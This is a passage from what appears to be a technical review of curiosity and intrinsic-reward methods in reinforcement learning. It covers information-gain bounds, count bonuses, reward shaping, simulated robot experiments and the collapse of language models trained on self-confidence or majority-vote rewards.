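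In this example, the agent would still learn only a finite amount in any particular world, provided nothing happens by chance. An answer in the first group has a prior probability of 1/8, so identifying it takes 3 bits. An answer in the second group takes 6 bits, and one in the third takes 11. Infinite entropy therefore removes the single limit that held for all worlds together, but in each deterministic world the agent can still learn at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that world's prior probability.

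But expected totals cannot be used to rank policies when they are infinite, which is also a problem for undiscounted count bonuses. Leike lists two remedies, discounting and a prior with finite entropy. Discounting makes the sum finite because an agent with a limited range of possible observations can expect only a limited number of bits from each one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses a prior with finite entropy, whose weights are proportional to 2^(−K(1+ε)), where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.1, the relative weight of a world that takes 100 bits to describe falls by a factor of 1,024. Simple worlds lose much less, and the entropy becomes finite.

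### Payments that shrink without running out

By contrast, the total from a count bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a room, grows without limit. The bonus falls to 0.01 by the ten-thousandth visit, but the total grows roughly as 2√N, reaching about 18.6 after a hundred visits and 198.5 after ten thousand.

The difference matters when an agent must choose between its intrinsic reward and a task reward. Suppose it can either take a single prize of 100 and stop, or stay in one room and collect the bonus. If it adds up rewards without discounting and has time for about 2,600 visits, it should refuse the prize. The agent in the eight-box world should accept any prize above 3, however much time it has, because it can never earn more than 3 bits from the boxes.

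Discounting removes most of this difference. With γ = 0.9, all future bonuses together are worth at most ten times the next one. After ten thousand visits, that is about 0.1, so an agent that once spent all its time in the room would now leave it for even a small reward elsewhere.

### Noise never stops paying

Suppose an agent predicts a fair coin, with tails coded as 0 and heads as 1, and its reward is the squared error of its prediction. If it predicts q, its average error is

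½q² + ½(1 − q)².

This is smallest at q = ½, where it equals 0.25. An agent that begins by predicting 0 has an average error of 0.5, which learning can halve but not reduce further. Once it has learned this, with γ = 0.9, tossing the coin forever is worth 2.5, while a predictable ball is worth nothing, however interesting it was at first.

When the reward is prediction error, noisier observations earn the agent more. A screen of 64 by 64 black-and-white pixels, each set independently by a coin toss, yields a summed squared error of 1,024 in every frame. A real discovery that changes fifty pixels yields far less.

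Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this in a simulated three-dimensional maze with a reward at the end. They added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The television distracted agents with a prediction-error reward, and they learned to reach the end much more slowly, although some succeeded when training ran long enough. Unlike the agent in the coin calculation, these agents also had a task reward.

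The coin in the calculation is a lasting target under the behavioural test for goal persistence, as is the screen of static. But the coin is useless as a target to a designer who added the reward to make the agent learn.

### A small task reward in one room

Take the hallway agent again, with a bonus of 1/√N for its Nth visit to a room, and let room A also pay a fixed task reward of 0.1 per visit. The agent looks one step ahead and enters whichever room pays more. It goes to room B only if

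1/√(n_B + 1) > 0.1 + 1/√(n_A + 1),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier visits. The right-hand side is always above 0.1. The hundredth visit to room B would pay exactly 0.1, so it never happens, and the agent enters room B at most 99 times in its life.

It takes a long time to use up those visits:

| Visit to room B | Visits to room A that must come first |
|---|---|
| 10th | 21 |
| 50th | 582 |
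| 90th | about 34,000 |
| 99th | about 3.9 million |

For most of this time, the agent appears to prefer room A, with occasional lapses. After the ninety-ninth lapse, it always goes to room A.

A more patient agent would behave the same way. Each room's total reward still falls with every visit, so choosing the room with the larger one remains optimal, as it was without the task reward. The weights affect only the timing. Doubling the bonus raises the limit from 99 visits to 399, and cutting the task reward to 0.001 raises it to 999,999. However small the task reward is, it eventually exceeds the bonus, provided that the agent keeps receiving it and the bonus fades to zero.

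An information reward stops outweighing the task reward sooner. Suppose room B holds the eight boxes, room A holds nothing to learn, and the agent values one bit at one unit of reward. The agent enters room B only when it expects to gain more than 0.1 bits there. Since it can expect to gain at most 3 bits in total, it will visit room B at most 30 times on average.

The intrinsic reward from a noisy source does not fade. If room B holds the fair coin and the intrinsic reward is the agent's squared prediction error, room B gives an average reward of 0.25, compared with 0.1 in room A. Once the agent has learned that the coin is fair, it will choose the coin every time. A designer could raise the task reward above 0.25, but someone could then add a second coin to room B and increase the intrinsic reward there.

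### Exploration that fades by design

Some ideal agents combine a task reward with information-seeking so that the task eventually takes priority. They are designed to explore more than AIXI, which may settle on a policy that looks good under its prior and never gather the evidence that would correct it.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp alternates between AIXI's policy and that of the information-seeking agent. Whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, the agent explores for one effective horizon, the stretch of future that matters appreciably under its discounting. Otherwise it takes one action in pursuit of task reward and checks again. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent eventually explores even when it expects to learn little.

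Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, analyse a version for a finite list of K possible environments and prove a limit on how often it explores. It starts an exploration phase only when the predictions of some environment on the list differ from the averaged predictions by more than a fixed amount, ε₁. Each phase adds at least ε₁² to that environment's running score, and the agent deletes an environment from the list when its score passes log(K/δ₁²), where δ₁ is an allowed probability of wrongly deleting the true environment. The number of phases is therefore at most about

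(K/ε₁²) log(K/δ₁²).

With eight environments, a discount factor of 0.9, an allowed loss of one tenth of the highest possible value and an overall failure probability of 10%, this comes to about 103,000 phases. The number is a worst-case guarantee and a poor guide to a typical run. But it is finite, so the agent must eventually stop exploring for good.

This version also explores with the task in mind. It considers only policies that would earn the most reward under its own averaged beliefs or in some environment still on the list. *Exploration Potential* (2016) turns the same idea into a measure of how much an agent still has to explore. The measure accounts for the reward structure and is roughly the agent's uncertainty about the value of the best policies. An agent learns to act optimally in the long run if and only if this measure converges to zero. The agent in the hallway could meet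 this condition without ever examining the wallpaper in room B, but a pure knowledge-seeker would have to examine it.

The agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), lets curiosity interrupt it at random. At every turn it considers expeditions, which are plans of m steps chosen to yield as much information as possible. It takes the next step of a given expedition with probability

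min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. The rest of the time, it acts for task reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that the total probability of exploring falls to zero. The proof relies on the entropy bound: a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the expected gain from any expedition has to vanish. They also prove that the agent's value converges to the best possible value in every computable environment, as long as the agent does not become more and more farsighted over time. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that destroys itself on the first turn, and can earn nothing afterwards, also satisfies it.

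Inq cannot commit to an expedition. To complete a three-step plan, it has to choose the plan afresh on each of three consecutive turns. The probability on each turn is at most 1/36, so it completes the plan at most once in 46,656 attempts. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because, if the agent always had to finish the long expeditions it began, its expected task reward would repeatedly drop sharply and its value would never converge to the optimum.

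Cohen and colleagues also ran an approximate version of Inq in small grid worlds with one reward dispenser, averaging over 50 simulations. They compared it with Thompson sampling, among other methods. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its confidence, and acts on it for a while. The two performed about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid, but Inq did better on a 20 by 20 grid. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Thompson sampling agent often picked a hypothesis that put the dispenser beyond its six-step planning horizon, and then moved at random. This problem comes from holding to one hypothesis with a short planning horizon, and need not apply to agents that plan further ahead.

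### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers often want a bonus that speeds up learning without changing what the agent should finally do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to build one. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and gives the agent an extra reward for each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot's playroom has a potential of 5 near the ball and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9. Walking up to the ball gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, walking away gives −5, and staying near the ball gives −0.5 per step. If the robot approaches and leaves on the next step, its discounted total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. If it approaches and stays forever, the rewards for staying have a discounted sum of −4.5, so the total is again 0. In general, the intermediate potentials cancel. The return of every policy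 that starts in state s₀ shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The original result covers potentials that depend only on the state of the environment, but count bonuses and prediction errors also depend on the agent's history. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to such rewards and shows how to convert existing bonuses into a neutral form. For a task that ends after a set number of steps, the method is to give the bonus as usual and subtract the accumulated amount, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. Without discounting, a hallway agent that alternates for four turns receives 3.41 in bonuses and one that always goes left receives 2.78, but each loses the full amount on the last step. If room A also gives a task reward of 0.1 per visit, the best policy with the converted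 bonus is to enter A on all four turns, whereas with the unconverted bonus it is to alternate.

A converted bonus can still affect training, because the agent receives the early bonuses before it has learned to expect the later deductions that offset them. In small grid worlds, Forbes and colleagues found that their method kept agents from settling on inferior policies and could speed up learning. But such a bonus never makes one course of action better than another overall, so it gives the agent no additional goal.

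Information gain comes close to this form. If the potential is minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs count as part of the state, the neutral bonus for one step is H − γH′, where H is the entropy before the step and H′ the entropy after it. Information gain is H − H′, which is the neutral bonus minus (1 − γ)H′. An agent rewarded for information gain should therefore behave like one that is instead penalized at each step by (1 − γ) times its remaining entropy. In the eight-box world with γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.3 per turn until the agent begins to narrow down the key's location, and zero once it knows the location. The drive gives the agent a reason to hurry while there is something to find out, and doesn't affect its choices afterwards.

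### What a fixed task reward settles

Room A gives the same reward of 0.1 on every visit, so the best policy keeps returning there even after the agent has nothing left to learn in the room. By the behavioural test, this is goal persistence, and it comes entirely from the task reward. The fading bonus only delays it. A task reward given only once, for finding the key, would not have this effect, because it would leave the agent with as little to pursue as the information reward did.

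Even a reward that never vanishes determines only the optimal policy, not what a trained agent comes to value. Suppose room A was on the left throughout training. An agent that learned to seek the 0.1 reward and an agent that learned to turn left would have earned the same reward in every episode. If someone swapped the rooms, the optimal policy would lead to the right, but the second agent would still turn left.

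## Simulation experiments: how curious agents' behaviour changes during training

An agent may never reach an optimal policy if its reward changes while it is still learning. Researchers have therefore run curious agents, mostly in simulated worlds, and recorded what they did. Typically the agent takes up an activity, practises it for a long time and then drops it. The recordings alone rarely show whether the reward disappeared, the agent forgot how to do the activity, or it could no longer find its way back to a reward that was still there.

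### A robot arm and two cubes

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm without a task, rewarding it only for the prediction error of its own world model. The arm had a gripper and stood over a bin with sloping walls, which held a red cube and a blue one. Training ran for 100,000 episodes of 20 seconds each, or about 23 days of simulated time.

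The system, called SelMo, repeats a loop. The arm acts and stores short stretches of experience. The world model draws a batch of 64 stretches and predicts, moment by moment, the state that came next. Each moment earns a reward of

r = tanh(10 × squared prediction error),

where tanh is a function that starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so that one huge error can't swamp everything else. A squared error of 0.1 earns 0.76, and one of 0.01 earns 0.10. The model then adjusts its weights to predict the batch better. The batch and its rewards go into a second store, from which the policy learns to repeat whatever paid well, and the new policy gathers more experience.

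SelMo does not update rewards that are already in the second store. The store holds 50,000 stretches, and new ones replace the oldest. At 64 stretches per batch, the policy therefore learns from a mixture of rewards from about 780 successive versions of the world model. If the reward for lifting a cube fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over those versions, the policy would learn as if lifting earned 0.5. Because of this lag, the arm keeps practising a movement for a while after the model can predict it. Groth and colleagues chose the arrangement for efficiency, not to make the arm more persistent.

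At first the arm pushed both cubes around equally. It learned to push a cube up the sloping wall, which made the cube easier to pick up. By about episode 15,000 it was handling the red cube more than the blue one and lifting it for sustained periods. Nothing in the reward refers to colour. Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting the red cube created a new source of prediction error, the cube's height, which reinforced the arm's interaction with that cube. By episode 25,000 the arm could lift reliably without the slope. After about 40,000 it took cubes outside the workspace and carried them over long distances, though not as high. At about 70,000 it was balancing cubes on their edges and corners, and after about 80,000 it began to move both cubes at once.

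The behaviour of a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints changed in similar ways. An episode ended early if the robot leaned more than 15 degrees, cutting off further reward, so it spent the first 2,000 episodes learning to stay upright. Then it stumbled forwards and backwards. Around episode 30,000 it began swinging its arms to take bigger steps, and shortly before episode 40,000 it balanced on one foot with the other leg stretched out. At about the same time it learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led it to sit down and try out movements on the ground. It went back to walking around episode 55,000, now with quick turns and backward leaps. After episode 70,000 it returned to balancing and added knee bends.

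The arm focused on lifting the red cube for perhaps 20,000 episodes, but on the cubes in general for the whole run. Groth and colleagues point out that it went on exploring the cubes' physical properties and never fell into the pointless spinning that others had seen in curious agents. That is a kind of lasting interest, but a fixed arm over a bin has little else to explore, so a bin with fifty different objects would be a better test.

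Groth and colleagues say that varied and recognisable behaviours emerged consistently, but the episode numbers in these timelines come from one training run with the arm and one with the humanoid. The labels "balancing" and "sitting" come from people watching videos, who would notice a cube standing on its corner but might overlook a change in the arm's movements that affected the prediction error just as much.

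### Lost interest or lost skill

To measure the changes, Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and scored each copy in 20 trials. They scored the arm on reaching and lifting each cube, and the humanoid on walking forwards and backwards. The arm lifted the red cube steadily between about episodes 20,000 and 35,000. Later copies lifted it less often, although the arm still interacted with the cubes.

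Groth and colleagues describe such skills as overwritten. A neural network stores all its behaviours in the same weights, so training it on a new behaviour changes the weights that produced the old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can affect any network whose training data keep changing.

The lifting score shows only what the arm does when left to itself. A policy would score badly whether it had forgotten how to lift or was simply doing something else. Part of the skill must have survived, because the arm carried cubes over long distances after episode 40,000, which requires grasping them. How much survived could be tested by taking the policy at episode 60,000, training it to lift, and seeing whether it learned faster than a policy that had never touched a cube. The humanoid's return to balancing is also ambiguous, since it may have kept the skill for 30,000 episodes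 or learned it again.

In a different experiment, Groth and colleagues used their saved policies in training a new policy to lift the red cube, this time with a reward for doing so. The new policy started from random weights but could use five of the saved policies, which stayed frozen, as ready-made skills. The team chose the five at random from one of three periods and repeated the training with five random seeds for each period.

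Policies saved between episodes 10,000 and 20,000, or between 20,000 and 30,000, sped up learning considerably. They helped about as much as extra hand-designed rewards for reaching and moving the cube. Groth and colleagues report no such benefit from policies saved in the first 10,000 episodes, before the arm had learned to lift.

A skill can therefore outlast the curiosity that produced it if someone copies it in time, much as the stored skills of Singh, Barto and Chentanez's playroom agent did. The frozen policies could lift a cube, but lifting was worth doing only once a new reward was added. The test also covered only one task on one robot, and the arm had already practised that task in the periods that supplied the useful copies. Groth and colleagues leave open how a system could work out by itself which behaviours are worth saving, especially if it never stops learning.

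They also suggest, but did not test, saving old versions of the world model and using each as a reward function. A frozen model no longer learns, so it will keep making the same prediction errors. If the arm were rewarded for the errors of the model from episode 15,000, lifting the red cube would presumably always earn reward, even though the arm's current model could predict every lift. The target would then be stable, but the reward would no longer lead the arm to anything it still had to learn.

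### A robot dog on a play mat

A real robot rewarded for learning progress also went through a series of changing targets, as agents rewarded for error do. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg and crouch to bite. It could detect whether it saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. It started with no information that any of these movements and sensor readings were related.

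The system divides the robot's experience into regions and trains a separate predictor in each. It then favours actions from the region with the fastest expected drop in prediction error, which keeps it from getting stuck on noise it can't learn to predict.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe most closely, the robot began with random actions and then only moved its head for a while. Next it bit in all directions, and then it bashed without looking at either toy. It returned to looking, now at the area around one toy, and then began biting the toy it could bite, often successfully. It went through a second period of this biting before it moved on to bashing the other toy successfully. Nobody had programmed this order, but it roughly follows the number of settings each action requires: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing.

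A run on the real robot took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a model of the play mat on them and ran 200 simulated experiments. In 34% of runs, the robot followed the full sequence they were checking for, in which looking came first and the robot tried both biting and bashing at random before directing them at the right toy. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and a period of successful bashing in 78%. Some runs followed a quite different order. In one, the robot concentrated on bashing before biting, and in another it bashed the right toy before settling on any other activity.

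Looking back in *What do we learn about development from baby robots?* (2015), lead researcher Oudeyer attributes these differences to small chance events and slight physical variations, since the robot's settings were identical each time. An observer who knows the reward rule can therefore predict that the robot will probably start with something simple, but can't say with any confidence what it will be doing at a given hour.

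Oudeyer and colleagues call an activity that currently yields learning progress a progress niche. A niche depends on the robot's body and history as well as on the toy, and it disappears as the activity becomes predictable. The robot probably kept its knowledge of an activity after losing interest in it. Each region had its own predictor, so learning about bashing should not have disturbed what the robot knew about biting. SelMo, by contrast, had to fit its whole policy into one network.

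In Oudeyer and colleagues' play mat experiment, the robot waited after every action until the toys had come to rest, so that each action met the same situation as the one before. They set it up this way so that the robot could learn in a reasonable time. The robot also chose each action for its immediate learning progress. In this setup the robot had no unfinished work to return to, so the experiment can't show whether a robot rewarded for learning progress would carry out a project.

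*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in a simulated room ten metres square. The agent could move around and push or twist nearby objects, which stayed where it left them. It had a world model and a second network that forecast the world model's errors several steps ahead, and it favoured actions with high forecast errors. The agent first learned to predict the effects of its own movement, and the world model's error fell. The error then rose again because the agent had turned to an object, which was harder to predict. By the end, the agent was interacting with the object in about 60% of frames.

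When there were two objects and the agent forecast errors 40 steps ahead, it went on to a further stage, gathering the objects together and playing with both at once. An otherwise identical agent that looked only five steps ahead never reached this stage. The agent has to bring the objects close together before it can benefit from having both, so an error-based reward can evidently support a short pursuit of this kind if the agent looks far enough ahead.

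### Targets that keep changing

A toy that behaves the same way every time can lose all its novelty, but many things people follow keep changing. A gardener who knew everything about her tomatoes on Monday has something new to learn by Friday.

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, built a test environment in which an agent chooses one of several hidden quantities to observe at each step, and a separate learner estimates each quantity. Some of the quantities drift at random between −50 and 50, whether or not the agent is observing them, so the longer the agent ignores one of these, the more it has to learn when it returns. If the drift has a variance of ξ² per step, the expected squared error of an estimate grows by about tξ² over t steps without an observation, as long as the quantity stays away from its limits. With ξ = 1, a quantity ignored for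 100 steps will typically be about 10 away from its last observed value.

Linke and colleagues compared 14 intrinsic rewards in this environment. They found that simple rewards for the amount of learning could guide the agent well, provided that each learner sped up when it could make progress and slowed down when it couldn't. They judged the agents by the accuracy of their estimates, not by how consistently they favoured any one quantity. Still, the set-up shows how a drive that depends on what the agent knows could keep bringing it back to the same thing for as long as it runs. The agent would stop returning if the thing stopped changing in ways it could learn.

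### Abandoning a reward that is still there

In the cases so far, the simplest explanation for a change of activity is that the old activity had stopped yielding intrinsic reward. But an agent can also abandon a place where plenty of intrinsic reward remains. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) named this problem detachment in *Go-Explore*.

In one example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes and earns a bonus for reaching new places. It happens to enter the west maze first and explores about half of it. A few random actions then take it into the east maze, where it also earns bonuses, and it explores that maze completely. The agent does not go back to the west maze, even though the unexplored half would still give it as much bonus as before.

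Two things keep the agent from returning to the unexplored half. It has already collected the bonuses along the path, so nothing rewards it for taking the first steps. It has also forgotten the route, because training in the east maze has overwritten it. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains the forgetting in terms of value estimates, which are hard to keep correct for distant areas that the agent no longer visits. The spent bonuses alone would not necessarily keep it away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward fifty steps away keeps 61% of its value, so an agent that remembered the route would still have good reason to return.

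Ecoffet and colleagues object to fixing this by letting the bonuses slowly grow back, because the agent could then repeatedly abandon one maze for the other. A table of visit counts, like the one Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave their agents, would at least show the agent which half of the maze it had missed.

Detachment and boredom look the same to an observer, because in both cases the agent stops going to the west maze. A bored agent has used up the reward there, but a detached agent stops going even though the maze would still give it the most reward, so it is failing by the standard of its own reward. A change in a curious agent's activity therefore does not by itself show that its reward changed.

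Go-Explore keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and how to reach each one. The algorithm picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports that this method averaged 43,791 points on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. On *Pitfall*, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same test conditions, it averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average.

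These scores do not prove that detachment had held the earlier methods back, because Go-Explore also solves a second problem, derailment, in which an agent tries to return to a promising place but its random exploratory moves throw it off a long and delicate route. The most direct evidence concerns derailment. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm a count bonus and the task of putting an object on a shelf. After a billion frames it had not succeeded once. In 18 of 20 runs, the arm got its gripper around the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, even though these rarely visited states were among the most rewarding it knew. The arm had found these states but could not reliably return to them. Detachment remains a hypothesis, and Ecoffet and colleagues present it as one.

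The version of Go-Explore that produced the Atari scores returns to a place by restoring a saved simulator state, so the agent doesn't need to remember the route or have the destination as a goal during this phase. Any persistence comes from the archive of saved states, and only a later phase of training produces a policy that can play the game without that archive.

### Curiosity alongside a task

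*Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had a task reward as well as a bonus, so their behaviour bears on the earlier proof that a lasting task reward eventually outweighs a fading bonus. The agents trained in small grid worlds where the only task reward comes at the end of a successful episode and is larger for a faster finish. The study compared agents with no bonus to agents with one of three: a count bonus, a prediction-error bonus, or an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the agent's own choice of actions. It also tested each bonus in a converted form that leaves the best policy unchanged, and trained ten agents for every combination of world and method.

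To compare behaviour, they let the trained agents move around for 5,000 steps and recorded how often each square was occupied. The divergence between two agents is the sum of the differences over all squares, divided by the number of steps. It ranges from 0, when they spend their time in exactly the same places, to 2, when their squares never overlap. A divergence of 0.40 means that one agent would have to spend a fifth of its time elsewhere to match the other. The averages, measured against agents without a bonus, were as follows:

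| Bonus | Locked door | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Count, converted | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy, converted | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Prediction error, converted | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Agents with a count bonus explored most in early training, and at the end they were still more likely than the others to leave familiar routes. Agents with an entropy bonus tended to keep returning to a few squares, although their bonus rewarded randomness. Agents with a prediction-error bonus behaved like the count agents, but to a lesser degree.

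In a larger version of the locked-door world, agents learned the task only with the count bonus, in four of ten runs with the plain version and six of ten with the converted one. In the four-room world, the bonuses mostly lowered the agents' task reward, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suspect that the bonuses distracted the agents from the goal.

The converted bonuses should not change the agents' final behaviour, but in seven of the twelve comparisons, agents trained with the plain bonuses behaved more like agents without a bonus than those trained with the converted bonuses did. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns optimal policies. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that training may be too short for the guarantee to take effect.

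A high divergence is not necessarily bad, because the agents without a bonus were imperfect. In the empty room, the agents with an entropy bonus diverged from them by 0.77 partly because they took better routes. The table does not compare two sets of agents trained without a bonus, so some of the differences may be variation between runs.

The most direct evidence of what remains as a bonus fades comes from the count agents, which still wandered at the end of training even though their bonus had shrunk. The remaining bonus may have caused this, or the wandering may have been a habit from early training that the task reward had not yet corrected. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues expect, and the formal analysis also suggests, that with enough time the count agents would end up with much the same policy as agents without a bonus, which would make the wandering temporary.

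They interpreted the agents' routes by eye from heatmaps, which show how much time an agent spends on each square. They chose small grids because they expected this kind of analysis to be too difficult in full video games. As they acknowledge, a heatmap leaves out the order of events. An agent that keeps moving between two rooms can produce much the same heatmap as one that spends the first half of its time in one room and the second half in the other.

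## Training experiments: language models rewarded for their own confidence

The simulated robots did activities less as learning reduced the reward for them. Some other rewards that an agent computes from its own state grow with learning. A language model rewarded for agreeing with itself does so more after each round of training, until it almost always gives the answer it gave most often at the start. Oudeyer and Kaplan's familiarity reward would similarly keep a robot returning to its ball.

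Engineers began rewarding language models for their own confidence because reference answers are expensive. In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the correct attempts more probable. This task reward requires a reference answer for every problem. A reward based on the model's confidence doesn't, so it can be used on any problem, including those that nobody has solved.

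### Confidence and agreement

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so its answer to the same question can vary between attempts.

Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread. For a vocabulary of V tokens, where token v has probability p(v), the reward at one step is

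r = Σ (1/V) log₂ [(1/V)/p(v)],

and the reward for a whole answer is the average over its steps. With only four tokens, an even spread earns 0. Putting 70% on one token and 10% on each of the others earns 0.62 bits, and putting 97% on one and 1% on each of the others earns 2.99.

A majority-vote reward depends on whether an attempt's final answer matches the most common one, which may have far less than half the votes. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets 12 five times, 14 twice and 9 once. Each attempt that ended in 12 earns 1 and the others earn 0, even if the correct answer is 14.

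Both rewards are intrinsic and non-stationary, since an attempt ending in 14 would start to earn 1 if 14 became the most common answer. But each step of training on the votes makes 14 less likely to become the most common answer.

### How the leading answer takes over

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the other. In each round, training multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to the power of its reward and then rescales the two so that they add up to one. The first round gives the majority answer

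0.6e / (0.6e + 0.4) = 0.80.

The result is the starting point for the next round. The table also shows what the same procedure does with an answer key, if the less common answer is the correct one:

| Round | Majority answer, rewarded by vote | Less common answer, rewarded by answer key |
|---|---|---|
| start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% |

The majority vote gives the same rewards whether the majority answer is right or wrong. It also has the opposite effect to a count bonus, which makes each visit to a room less attractive than the last.

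He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive this multiplication from a standard training objective, the expected reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the model's current probabilities. For a fixed set of votes, the optimal update multiplies the majority answer's probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling, so the example has β = 1. In real training, the model moves only part of the way to that optimum before it votes again. They prove that the majority answer's probability still converges to one if the same answer keeps winning and each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance. In the example, each round eventually reduces the combined probability of the other answers by about 63%.

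To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four maths problems, with 1,024 attempts per step. The leading answer never changed on any of the four. On one problem, the leading answer's share of the attempts rose from 6.6% at the start to 18% at step 10, 80% at step 20 and 99% at step 50.

The theorem covers only majority voting. He and colleagues sketch a similar argument for several other confidence rewards, which relies on the reward being higher for answers the model already finds more probable. That argument does not cover self-certainty, which depends on the whole spread of probabilities rather than the probability of the answer given. The broader claim that all these rewards sharpen a model's initial preferences therefore rests partly on experiments. In one experiment, they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability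 of its own text as the reward. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right, or the reverse, on only three problems.

### Early gains and later collapse

For their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, on about 17,000 maths problems. They compared majority voting, self-certainty and three other rewards based on token probabilities. They also varied the randomness of the attempts, the number of attempts per problem, the number of updates per batch, and the strength of a penalty for drifting from the original model.

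Early in training, majority voting did at least as well as an answer key on three sets of competition problems. After that, the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. Nearly every setting ended this way. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, performance still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

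Runs collapsed sooner when more attempts voted on each problem. Those with 32 attempts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole first pass. Extra votes identify the leading answer more reliably, but they also make training strengthen that answer more consistently.

The rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the complete text, which is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.35 for ten tokens and about 0.00003 for a hundred, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two rewards that averaged over tokens led it to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty declined more slowly.

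He and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable, but some of their own runs did not collapse, though they might have with longer training. Rewarding self-certainty stayed stable with any number of attempts but brought little improvement. In a model that had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, the rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout training, while in a base model from the same family their accuracy had fallen to nearly zero by step 200.

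Other experiments make self-certainty look less safe. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that majority voting remained stable only for a maths-specialised model on maths problems, and that self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps even in that setting. In *Two is better than one* (2026), self-certainty alone reduced a model's answers to templates of about 100 tokens, so the paper combines it with a voting reward. Collapse is evidently common, and its timing depends heavily on the model, but these results do not prove that it always happens.

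The models He and colleagues used had at most 8 billion parameters. Within that range, being larger did not help. In two comparisons, the smaller model lasted longer than the larger one.

### Why small sets of problems are safer

The clearest exception is the number of training problems. He and colleagues gave every run 600 steps and varied only the size of the problem set. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the runs at the smaller sizes with three random seeds, every run on 512 problems collapsed and none on 32 did.

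Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this by the parameters that problems share. In his model each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. Some parameters affect only one problem, while a shared parameter tilts all of them towards the same answer. If the model makes three attempts per problem and answers plus with probability p, the vote pushes that problem towards plus with an average strength of

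F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

If the model answers plus 60% of the time on one problem and minus 60% of the time on another, their pushes on the shared parameter are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If chance then tilts both problems five points towards plus, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025, so the shared parameter moves further towards plus and the tilt grows. Once the model gives each problem's leading answer more than about 79% of the time, the pushes reduce a small tilt instead.

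With N problems, each problem's own parameters receive 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives all of it. So with more problems, each one takes longer to settle, which gives a shared tilt more time to grow. Beyond a critical number of problems, they all end with the same answer. Doubling the strength of the shared influence cuts that number to roughly a quarter.

Ding also trained a small neural network of the type used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in this network, but the theory's predictions from the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

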